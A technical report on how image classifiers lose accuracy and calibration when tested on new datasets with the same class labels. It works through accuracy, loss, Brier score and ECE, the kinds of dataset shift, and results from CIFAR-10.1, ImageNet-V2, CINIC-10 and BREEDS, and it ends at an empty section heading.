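# How image classifiers perform on a related dataset with the same class labels: accuracy, loss and calibration under dataset shift

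## Classifiers, test sets and the kinds of dataset shift

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "airplane", "bird" or "ship". Engineers train it on a collection of labelled pictures, called the source dataset, and usually test it on pictures held back from that collection. A harder test uses a new dataset of pictures from another time or place, with the same class names. On the new dataset, the classifier's accuracy usually falls, its loss rises, and the probabilities it gives its answers no longer match how often those answers are right. The cause is called dataset shift, which means any difference between the two datasets in how images and labels occur together.

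### From an image to a predicted class

Most image classifiers today are neural networks. Given an image and $K$ classes, the network computes $K$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

$$\hat p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

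Suppose the raw scores for "airplane", "bird" and "ship" are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, "airplane", and the confidence is that probability, 0.6. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the scores by the same positive number, which raises or lowers the confidence without changing the predicted class.

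### What a held-out test score measures

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, spell out the reasoning behind an ordinary test score. Suppose that pairs of an image $x$ and a label $y$ come from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The quantity of interest is the error rate of the classifier $f$ over all of $\mathcal{D}$,

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y]\big],$$

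where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Nobody can compute this, because nobody has all of $\mathcal{D}$. So researchers draw a test set from $\mathcal{D}$ and take the error rate there as an estimate. With 10,000 test images the estimate is a good one: a 95% confidence interval reaches at most about one percentage point either way, provided that nobody has tuned the classifier on those same images.

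All of this applies only to $\mathcal{D}$. If the new images come from another distribution $\mathcal{D}'$, the relevant quantity is $L_{\mathcal{D}'}(f)$, which the old test score does not estimate. Recht and colleagues call the difference between the error rates $L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)$ and $L_{\mathcal{D}'}(f)$ the distribution gap. A larger test set from $\mathcal{D}$ does not shrink this gap, because it is not caused by sampling error.

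### Five predictions and how to score them

Accuracy is one of several measures of a classifier's performance, and the others don't always change with it. The table shows five invented predictions over three classes. The last two columns give each image's contribution to the loss and to the Brier score, both explained below.

| Image | Label | Airplane | Bird | Ship | Confidence | Correct? | Loss | Squared error |
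|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | airplane | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | yes | 0.105 | 0.015 |
| 2 | bird | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | yes | 0.105 | 0.015 |
| 3 | ship | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | no | 2.996 | 1.715 |
| 4 | airplane | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | yes | 0.511 | 0.260 |
| 5 | bird | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | yes | 0.511 | 0.260 |

**Accuracy** is the share of images whose predicted class $\hat y_i$ equals the label $y_i$:

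$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i] = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

**Negative log-likelihood** (NLL), the usual meaning of "loss", looks only at the probability that the classifier gave to the labelled class:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln \hat p_{i,y_i} = \frac{4.228}{5} \approx 0.846$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) write the loss as a sum in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Dividing the sum by $n$ makes losses comparable across test sets of different sizes. The confident mistake on image 3 accounts for about 71% of the total.

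**The Brier score** compares the whole list of probabilities with the ideal list, which has 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat p_{i,k} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\big)^2 = \frac{2.265}{5} = 0.453$$

Some authors also divide by $K$, so Brier scores from different papers may be on different scales. The Brier score also penalizes confident mistakes, but each image can contribute at most 2, whereas the NLL has no upper limit. If the probability of "ship" for image 3 fell from 0.05 to 0.005 and that of "airplane" rose by the same amount, accuracy would not change, the NLL would rise from 0.846 to 1.306, and the Brier score would rise only from 0.453 to 0.487.

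**Calibration** is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the label and $\hat P$ the confidence. Of all predictions at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. No finite test set can check this at every value of $p$, so **expected calibration error** (ECE) sorts the predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the images:

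$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

With ten bins of equal width, images 1 to 3 are in one bin, where accuracy is 2/3 and confidence is 0.9, a gap of 0.233. Images 4 and 5 are in another, where accuracy is 1 and confidence is 0.6, a gap of 0.4. The ECE is therefore $0.6 \times 0.233 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.30$.

With two bins instead of ten, all five images fall in the upper bin, where accuracy is 0.8 and average confidence is 0.78, so the ECE drops to 0.02. The classifier is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others, and these errors cancel within the wide bin. Using only five images exaggerates the problem, but *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) names dependence on binning as a major limitation of ECE, along with sensitivity to small test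 sets. The Brier score needs no bins and covers the probabilities of all the classes, while ECE covers only the probability of the predicted class. A low ECE also does not make a classifier useful. On a balanced three-class test set, a classifier that gave every class a probability of 1/3 would have an ECE of zero but be right only a third of the time.

### The datasets

Much of the evidence on dataset shift involves CIFAR-10, which began as a small part of a collection called Tiny Images. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman (2007), in *Tiny images*, gathered about 80 million colour pictures of 32×32 pixels by entering nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, into internet search engines. Nobody verified the labels by hand, and Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, considered the collection less suitable for evaluating algorithms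 because of its many errors. MIT withdrew it in 2020 over derogatory category names and offensive images (The Next Web, 2020).

The 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 come from the Tiny Images dataset and were labelled by paid students. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 of the test pictures in each class.

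ImageNet has larger photographs and far more classes. The full collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 WordNet categories by August 2014, but in classification work "ImageNet" usually means the 1,000-class subset from an annual competition. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives the size of that subset as 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 evaluation images. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk checked them. Each image has one label, and the organisers chose the 1,000 classes so that none is a subcategory of another. Because the organisers kept the competition's test labels hidden, most papers use the 50,000 "validation" images as the test set when they report accuracy.

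ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C contain corrupted copies of the original test images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Each image therefore has 75 corrupted versions, all with the original label. They also made four extra corruptions, so some papers count 19. They asked researchers not to train on the corruptions because the aim was to test classifiers on corruptions they had not been trained for.

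The corruption benchmarks are convenient because the experimenter controls exactly what changes. But Roschewitz and colleagues complain that most studies of calibration under shift use only these benchmarks, although results on synthetic corruptions do not always carry over to realistic shifts.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write $p(x, y)$ for the joint distribution of images and labels. It factorises in two equivalent ways:

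$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

$p(x)$ describes which images occur and how often, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label for a given image. $p(y)$ is the share of images in each class, and $p(x \mid y)$ describes what the images in a class look like. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, sort the common types of shift by which of these four distributions change and which stay fixed.

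**Covariate shift** changes $p(x)$ but leaves $p(y \mid x)$ the same. González and colleagues give the example of a camera with a damaged sensor or new lighting, which photographs the same objects in the same proportions but produces different pictures. A lightly fogged photograph of a goldfish in ImageNet-C is close to this ideal, since anyone would still label it "goldfish". With heavier corruption, it is hard to maintain that $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, because a picture in which nobody can see the goldfish no longer determines its label. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes ImageNet-C images, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often obscures the object, while *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* uses severity 5 in all its experiments. "Accuracy on ImageNet-C" may therefore refer to rather different tests in different papers.

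**Label shift** changes the class proportions $p(y)$ but not $p(x \mid y)$. González and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns the handwritten digits 0 to 9 and then has to read binary numbers in the same handwriting. The zeros and ones look the same as in training, but the other eight digits no longer appear.

Label shift changes $p(y \mid x)$ for ambiguous images, even though the appearance of each class stays the same. For example, a certain kind of blurry picture might turn up twice as often among cats as among dogs. If the dataset has equal numbers of both, the probability that such a picture shows a cat is 2/3. If dogs outnumber cats nine to one, it is $2/(2+9)$, or about 18%. A classifier that learned the first probability is overconfident on the second dataset. González and colleagues note that a classifier cannot, in general, be well calibrated on two samples that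 differ by label shift.

**Concept shift** changes $p(y \mid x)$ because the meaning of a label has changed. According to Krizhevsky's page, neither "automobile" nor "truck" in CIFAR-10 includes pickup trucks. Suppose two later datasets use the same ten class names, but one labels pickups "truck" and the other labels them "automobile". The same photograph of a pickup then has a different correct label in each, and no classifier given only the photograph can be right in both. The shift from CIFAR-10 to either dataset is a less clear case of concept shift, because CIFAR-10 should contain no pickups. Its $p(y \mid x)$ is therefore undefined for them, and adding them also changes $p(x)$.

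The mix of subclasses within a class can also shift while the class keeps its meaning, as when "airplane" covers mostly airliners in one dataset and mostly stealth bombers in another. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes this sub-population shift as a change of weights in a mixture, from $\sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i(x,y)$ to $\sum_i \beta_i\, p_i(x,y)$, where each $p_i$ is the distribution of one subpopulation. This can be a covariate shift, since every bomber is still an airplane, but a classifier trained on few bombers may do badly on them.

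These categories are idealisations, and they overlap. If every image unmistakably belongs to one class, a change in class proportions meets the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. González and colleagues avoid this overlap by requiring that covariate shift also change $p(x \mid y)$. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, the two cannot be distinguished from data alone. Covariate shift and label shift remain the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, but *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that neither is sufficient by itself for common tasks.

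Two photograph collections with the same class names seem likely to differ in several ways at once, because different sources bring different cameras, subclasses and labelling rules. Only label shift is easy to exclude by design. If both test sets hold equal numbers of every class, $p(y)$ is the same in both, and any drop in performance must come from what the images in each class look like.

### Mild shift, moderate shift and images outside every class

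The size of a shift matters as well as its kind. In this report, a shift is mild if the new test set comes from the same image source as the original and was built by the same procedure. The standard examples are CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which Recht and colleagues built by repeating the original procedures. A shift is moderate if the new dataset has photographs under the same class names but from another source, or chosen by another procedure. For example, CINIC-10 adds ImageNet pictures to the CIFAR-10 classes. The literature has no agreed threshold between mild and moderate. Both words describe how the dataset was made, so a mild shift may still reduce a classifier's accuracy considerably.

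In both cases, every test image belongs to one of the classifier's classes. A separate line of research deals with images that belong to none of them, such as a photograph of a bare brick wall given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Softmax probabilities always add up to 1 over the classifier's classes, so it will label the wall as one of them, such as a truck or a ship, sometimes with high confidence. The task there is to detect and reject such images, and accuracy over the ten classes is meaningless for them. Both situations are commonly called "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Roschewitz and colleagues distinguish them by using "semantic OOD" for images unrelated to the task and "shifted" for a new dataset with the same classes.

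## Why the same label covers different images

Two datasets can both have an "airplane" class and still differ in $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of images given the label. People who build a dataset decide where to look for pictures, what to search for, which results to keep and how to shrink them, and each decision changes that distribution.

CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 are convenient for following these decisions because they have the same ten class names and image size. In *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) kept all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and added 210,000 from ImageNet. The table compares how the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet parts were created.

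| Step | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet part of CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Internet search engines, through Tiny Images | Flickr and other search engines, through ImageNet |
| Contents of a class | Pictures found under related WordNet keywords | A group of related ImageNet categories |
| Human check | Students followed written rules for each class, and researchers checked their choices | Mechanical Turk workers had checked each picture against its ImageNet category |
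| Resizing | Tiny Images already held the pictures at 32×32 pixels | Darlow and colleagues shrank larger photographs to 32×32 pixels |
| Pictures per class | 6,000 | 21,000 |

### Where the pictures come from

The scenes in a dataset depend partly on which websites its pictures come from. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) compares YFCC, which contains pictures that users uploaded to Flickr, with CC and DataComp, whose pictures come from across the web. YFCC leans heavily towards outdoor scenes and people interacting, while the other two have more advertisements, infographics and other professional graphics. A picture of a dog is therefore probably more likely to show it running along a beach if it comes from YFCC, and more likely to be a dog food advertisement if it comes from DataComp. Filtering also affects what the pictures show. DataComp has the fewest distinct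 objects per picture, possibly because its makers kept web pictures that resembled ImageNet's.

These differences are large enough for a classifier to tell which dataset a single picture came from. Torralba and Efros introduced this test, called "Name That Dataset", in 2011, and the classifiers of the time did well at it. Over the next decade researchers built much larger and more varied datasets, partly in the hope of reducing such bias. Liu and He repeated the test in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), using a million training pictures from each of YFCC, CC and DataComp. Their network named the right dataset for 84.7% of held-out pictures, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. They also tested all 20 combinations of three datasets from a set of six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7% and exceeded 80% in 16 of the combinations.

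The network might have relied on something trivial, such as each collection's JPEG compression settings. To check this, Liu and He degraded both the training and test pictures with noise, blur, colour changes or lower resolution. Accuracy fell but stayed far above chance, at 68.4% even for 32×32-pixel pictures, the size used in CIFAR-10. They also drew three fake "datasets" at random from YFCC alone. With few enough training pictures, a network could memorise which fake dataset each one came from, but on held-out pictures it was right only about 33% of the time, the chance level for three datasets drawn from the same source.

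People are much worse than classifiers at telling which collection an image came from. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% accuracy, even though they could browse the training images for as long as they liked. Two collections may therefore look much alike to a person and still differ in ways that a classifier can use.

However, YFCC, CC and DataComp have no common list of classes, so these experiments only show a difference in $p(x)$. If one collection has more weddings and another more trainers, a network can use that to tell the collections apart, even if both depict weddings and trainers in the same way. Measuring a change in $p(x \mid y)$ requires comparing images of the same class from different collections.

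### What the search terms bring in

CIFAR-10's creators used WordNet to list nouns for each class, such as kinds of airplane or kinds of bird, and then chose from the Tiny Images pictures that had those nouns as keywords. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues recovered the keyword for every CIFAR-10 picture by finding its exact duplicate in Tiny Images. The 25 most common keywords in each class, 250 in all, cover more than 95% of the dataset.

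The most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth_bomber". It accounts for 0.92% of all CIFAR-10 images, or about 9% of the airplanes, since each class is a tenth of the dataset. "Airbus" is second and "stealth_fighter" third. The clearly military keywords on the list make up about 40% of the class, a much larger share than at a passenger airport.

Other classes are also skewed. The most common bird keyword is "cassowary", and about 35% of the bird images come from keywords for flightless birds such as ostriches, emus and rheas. About 40% of the frog images come from keywords for toads. A few cat images come from the keyword "bedspread", presumably because a cat was lying on one.

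For CINIC-10, Darlow and colleagues listed the ImageNet categories that belonged under each class name, pooled their images and drew 21,000 per class at random. They chose that number because the smallest pool, for trucks, had only 21,939 images. The share of airliners among the airplane images therefore depends on how many ImageNet had, and there is no reason to expect it to match the share in CIFAR-10. Some category files were also empty even after repeated download attempts, so a few subclasses may be missing.

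A search term can also return images of the wrong thing. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2023) gives the example of "puma", which WordNet lists as another name for the cougar but which on the web usually refers to the sportswear brand. Someone then has to remove the pictures of shoes from the search results.

### What the annotators keep

Annotators throw out the shoes, but they may also reject pictures that do show the right thing. Let $S = 1$ mean that a candidate picture gets into the dataset. By Bayes' rule, the pictures that get in have the distribution

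$$p(x \mid y, S=1) = p(x \mid y)\,\frac{P(S=1 \mid x, y)}{P(S=1 \mid y)}$$

The kinds of pictures that annotators accept more often than average make up a larger share of the finished class than of the candidate pool. Suppose that half of the candidate bird pictures are close portraits and half show a distant bird in flight. If annotators accept 90% of the portraits and 30% of the flight pictures, portraits will make up $0.45/(0.45+0.15)$, or 75%, of the finished class. Every picture in the class has the right label, but the mix of pictures differs from that of the candidate pool.

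Shirali and Hardt tested how much this matters by rebuilding ImageNet without annotators. They searched the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, and kept a picture if its caption contained a name for an ImageNet class and was close enough in meaning to that class's definition. If selection depends only on the caption, and the caption carries little information about the picture beyond its class, the fraction in the formula is close to 1 and selection hardly changes $p(x \mid y)$. The new dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 pictures in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

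In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's pictures were significantly more varied than ImageNet's. This comparison used numerical summaries of the pictures from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost 5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on LAIONet, and they tended to do worse in the classes where LAIONet was more varied.

LAIONet's images don't seem to be inherently harder to classify, because CLIP's accuracy as a classifier differed by only 2% between the two datasets. That comparison may understate LAIONet's difficulty, though, since LAION's makers had used CLIP to discard images that did not match their captions. This filtering also means that the selection depended partly on the images themselves. If CLIP mostly discarded unusual images, an unfiltered collection would be even more varied than LAIONet.

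Stricter annotation gives more uniform classes. The clearest evidence comes from ImageNet-V2, which has three versions that differ in selection frequency, the share of annotators who accepted a picture as an example of its class. The version with an average selection frequency of 0.73 was about as varied as LAIONet, while the version with an average of 0.93 was less varied and closer to ImageNet.

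The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were given written rules, one of which excluded pictures with two objects of the class. The procedure for building CINIC-10 includes no such check of the ImageNet pictures. Darlow and colleagues warn readers used to CIFAR-10 that these pictures are noisier and the objects are not always cropped and centred.

### What shrinking hides

Darlow and colleagues shrank the ImageNet photographs to a width of 32 pixels with a box filter, which replaces each block of pixels with its average. A goat that takes up a quarter of the width of a photograph ends up eight pixels wide. Cropping the photograph around the goat before shrinking it could make the goat fill most of the frame. The two pictures would have the same format and label, but the uncropped one would give a classifier far less detail about the goat.

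Darlow and colleagues also plotted how often each colour intensity occurs in the two parts of CINIC-10. The two histograms nearly match, but this does not show that the content matches. A histogram records how many pixels have each intensity, but not where they are, so shuffling a picture's pixels leaves it unchanged. The plot also pools all ten classes, so relabelling every deer as a ship would not change it.

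In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) added CINIC-10's ImageNet pictures to a CIFAR-10 training set and measured the error on CIFAR-10. The error kept falling as they added more, so the ImageNet pictures evidently have much in common with CIFAR-10's, but it fell more slowly than when they added further CIFAR-10 pictures.

Extra training images from a different source don't always help. When De Silva and colleagues added heavily rotated or blurred images to the training set, the first few lowered the error on normal images, but adding more raised it again. Their explanation is that more data, if similar enough, makes the result of training depend less on chance, but too much of the wrong kind pulls the classifier towards the wrong boundary between classes.

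### A class as a mixture of subclasses

To see what such differences do to accuracy, treat a class $y$ as a weighted mixture of subclasses, as in the earlier description of sub-population shift. If $\pi_s$ is the share of the class that belongs to subclass $s$, and $a_s$ is the classifier's accuracy on that subclass, the accuracy on the whole class is

$$a_y = \sum_s \pi_s\, a_s.$$

Suppose that a classifier recognises 98% of military jets and 80% of airliners as airplanes. If the source dataset has 70% jets and 30% airliners, its accuracy on airplanes is

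$$0.7 \times 98\% + 0.3 \times 80\% = 92.6\%.$$

If the new dataset has 20% jets and 80% airliners, it is

$$0.2 \times 98\% + 0.8 \times 80\% = 83.6\%.$$

Accuracy on the class has fallen by nine points, although the classifier's accuracy on each kind of airplane is unchanged. With two subclasses, the fall equals the change in proportion times the difference in accuracy, here $0.5 \times 18$ points. A new dataset with only military jets would instead have raised the accuracy to 98%.

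Changing only the proportions of these jets and airliners cannot bring accuracy on airplanes below 80%, because a weighted average never falls below its smallest term. If accuracy on the new dataset is 70%, something besides the proportions must have changed. Perhaps its airliners are smaller in the frame, or it contains a third kind of airplane that the classifier often mislabels. If airplanes are one of ten equally large classes and accuracy on the other nine stays the same, a nine-point fall on airplanes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.9 points. A large overall fall therefore requires either changes in many classes or a very large change in a few.

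The same sum works if the subclasses are portraits and distant views, or images with white backgrounds and cluttered ones, instead of kinds of object. Datasets seldom have labels for any of these subclasses, so the $\pi_s$ and $a_s$ are usually unknown.

### Subclasses missing from the source dataset

A new dataset may also contain subclasses that the source dataset lacks. The source dataset's held-out test set has no pictures of them either, so it can't be used to estimate the classifier's accuracy on them.

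In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) isolated this case by grouping ImageNet's classes into broader ones, such as "bear", and randomly splitting the original classes within each group into two halves. They trained a classifier to predict the broad classes on one half and tested it on the other. Because all the images come from ImageNet, the cameras, websites and annotators are much the same for both halves, which differ mainly in their subclasses.

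The researchers had to repair WordNet's groups first, because WordNet is a hierarchy of word meanings and the things in some groups don't look alike. Umbrellas and roofs, for example, are both "coverings". The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a widely used neural network. The number in each task's name is its number of broad classes.

| Task | Example: trained on | Example: tested on | Accuracy, seen subclasses | Accuracy, unseen subclasses | Unseen, after retraining the last layer |
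|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | Birds: ten kinds, including quail and king penguin | Ten others, including goose and albatross | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | Home appliances: washer, microwave, Crock Pot, vacuum | Toaster, espresso maker, space heater, dishwasher | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | Bears: sloth bear, American black bear | Polar bear, brown bear | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
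| Non-living-26 | Trucks: fire engine, pickup | Tractor, forklift | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

The drops range from 29 to 46 points. To check whether the two halves of a class simply have too little in common, Santurkar and colleagues gave people a similar task. Annotators saw example pictures from two broad classes, without being told the names, and sorted new pictures into the two groups. They did almost as well on the unseen subclasses as on the seen ones, and in Living-17 and Entity-30 the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way task, the best network beat the annotators on the seen subclasses but did worse than they did on the unseen ones.

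The last column of the table shows accuracy after the researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, on labelled pictures of the new subclasses. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. The network had evidently learned features that can distinguish a polar bear from a fox, but its final layer had not learned to connect them with the right classes. Networks trained from scratch on the new subclasses were more accurate than the retrained one.

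BREEDS is a harsher test than most real changes of dataset because its training and test sets share no subclasses. CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, for example, surely both contain airliners. A weighted average like the one for airplanes gives a rough estimate for a milder shift. If 70% of a new dataset belonged to familiar subclasses and 30% to unfamiliar ones, and accuracy on each group matched Living-17, the overall accuracy would be $0.7 \times 92.4\% + 0.3 \times 58.2\%$, or about 82%. Accuracy also depends on how unfamiliar the new subclasses are. When Santurkar and colleagues chose halves that were further apart in the hierarchy, accuracy on the unseen half fell further, while accuracy on the seen half hardly changed.

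### When the label means something else

These calculations treat every label as correct. That is reasonable for a polar bear labelled "bear", but a forklift is less obviously a truck. Part of the especially large fall in accuracy on Non-living-26 may be due less to the network's limitations than to disagreement about what belongs in a class.

CINIC-10 has clearer cases, such as the cows and goats that Darlow and colleagues note in its "deer" class. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has learned "deer" from animals such as elk, moose and roe deer. If it labels one of these cows "horse", that counts as an error, but "deer" would be just as wrong, because none of the ten classes fits a cow. If 5% of the labels in a new dataset break the source dataset's rules in this way, a classifier that followed those rules perfectly would score about 95%, and better training on the source dataset could not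 recover the other 5%.

When a picture contains several objects, more than one label can be right. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) finds that more than a fifth of ImageNet's pictures contain objects from several of its classes, and that the official label is often not what people consider the main object. This happens because the search query used to find a picture typically determines its label, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). A photograph of a guitar on a couch is labeled "acoustic guitar" if it was found in a search for guitars, but "studio couch" if it was found in a search for couches.

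Suppose that 20% of the pictures in a test set show two valid objects, and that a classifier always names one of them but picks the labelled one only half the time. It loses ten points of accuracy on the test set, even though the objects it names in these pictures are really there. When two datasets with the same share of such pictures are compared, these accuracy losses may not cancel completely, because a classifier can learn the labelling patterns of its source dataset. For instance, it may learn that a picture with both a guitar and a couch usually has the label "acoustic guitar". This helps on a held-out test set from the same searches, but it can hurt on a new dataset where more of these pictures came from searches for couches.

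Accuracy alone cannot separate these disputed errors from real ones, so someone has to look at the pictures again. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* proposes marking the position of every object in a picture that belongs to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With these labels, "studio couch" counts as a correct answer for the guitar picture, while "truck" still counts as an error.

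## Mild shift: test sets remade by the original recipe

Classifiers can lose accuracy even on a new test set designed to match the original's sources, subclasses and annotators. Recht and colleagues built such test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Every classifier they tested did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and, for neural networks, by 10 to 14 points on ImageNet.

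### Building CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10's creators left some of the Tiny Images pictures under their keywords unused, so Recht and colleagues could take new pictures from the same source under the same keywords. One of them took the role of the student annotators, looking at the existing CIFAR-10 pictures for each keyword and then choosing new ones from the remainder according to the original written instructions. Another took the role of the researchers who had checked the students' work, and removed pictures that were unclear or broke the rules.

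Author A picked about 9,000 candidates. From those that passed the check, the researchers drew about 2,000 at random so that each keyword kept its share from the old set. Stealth bombers, for example, make up 0.94% of the new set, almost exactly their share of the old one. The researchers kept the set small because a larger one might have forced them to accept doubtful pictures for keywords with few good ones left. They also removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 pictures, and they ran no classifier on the new pictures until they had finished collecting them, so they could not have favoured pictures that were hard for particular classifiers.

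### Building ImageNet-V2

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues remade the validation set, whose photographs came almost entirely from Flickr. They searched Flickr for the WordNet names of each class and mostly took photographs from the year after July 2012, when the competition data came out, because ImageNet might have exhausted the good pictures from earlier years. They sorted the results by upload date rather than by Flickr's "relevance" ordering, because that ordering may depend on a classifier trained on ImageNet, which would put pictures that such classifiers recognise at the top. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

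Mechanical Turk workers then saw the definition of a class with a grid of 48 pictures, and ticked every picture that contained an object of that class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. Each grid included a few original validation pictures, so the same workers also supplied selection frequencies for those.

Selection frequency varies a lot between classes. Workers nearly always ticked African elephants, but many confused "nail", the fastener, with fingernails. The researchers therefore matched each class separately. They sorted the old pictures of a class into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new pictures with the same mix. If half of the old pictures were in the top band, five of the ten new ones came from that band.

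Finally, they looked through all 10,000 pictures and replaced any that were wrong or atypical. In one round, about half of the great white shark pictures showed museum models or statues, which were rarer in the original set, so they replaced some with pictures of live sharks. This review raised a ResNet's accuracy on the new set by about four points, so it cannot have caused the drop.

### How far accuracy fell

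The classifiers in the table differ widely in age and design. AlexNet dates from 2012 and PNASNet from 2018, and the "random features" classifier uses a single layer of randomly chosen filters.

| Dataset | Classifier | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
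| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and the better ones lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but their error rates grew by a larger factor. The PyramidNet's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, or 2.8 times, while cuda-convnet's roughly doubled, from 11.5% to 22.5%. In their earlier paper on CIFAR-10 alone, Recht and colleagues had already noticed that more accurate classifiers tended to have larger relative increases in error.

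### The fitted lines

When Recht and colleagues plotted new accuracy against original accuracy, the classifiers lay close to a straight line on each dataset. With accuracies in percent, the lines are

$$a_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,a_{\text{orig}} - 72.7 \quad \text{(CIFAR-10)}$$

$$a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{orig}} - 20.2 \quad \text{(ImageNet)}$$

For the Wide ResNet, the CIFAR-10 line gives $1.69 \times 95.9 - 72.7 = 89.4$, compared with a measured 89.7. For ResNet-152, the ImageNet line gives 66.7, compared with a measured 67.0.

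Because both slopes are above 1, the expected drop shrinks as classifiers improve. On CIFAR-10, it is 10.6 points for a classifier with 90% original accuracy and 5.1 points for one with 98%. On ImageNet, it shrinks much more slowly, from 13.6 points at 60% to 11.4 points at 80%.

The lines are good approximations only within the accuracy range of the networks they describe. An older method without a neural network scored 35.1% on the original ImageNet pictures and 24.1% on the new ones, where the line gives 18.8%. A fit on the probit scale works better across the whole range.

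Some results depart slightly from the trend. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training picture, added only 0.12 points to one network's accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set but about 1.5 points to its accuracy on the new pictures.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to 204 ImageNet classifiers. The 78 trained in the ordinary way on the standard ImageNet data again followed one trend almost exactly. Training on far more data sometimes helped a little. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points above the trend on ImageNet-V2, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google pictures scored slightly below it.

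### Tuning, chance or different pictures

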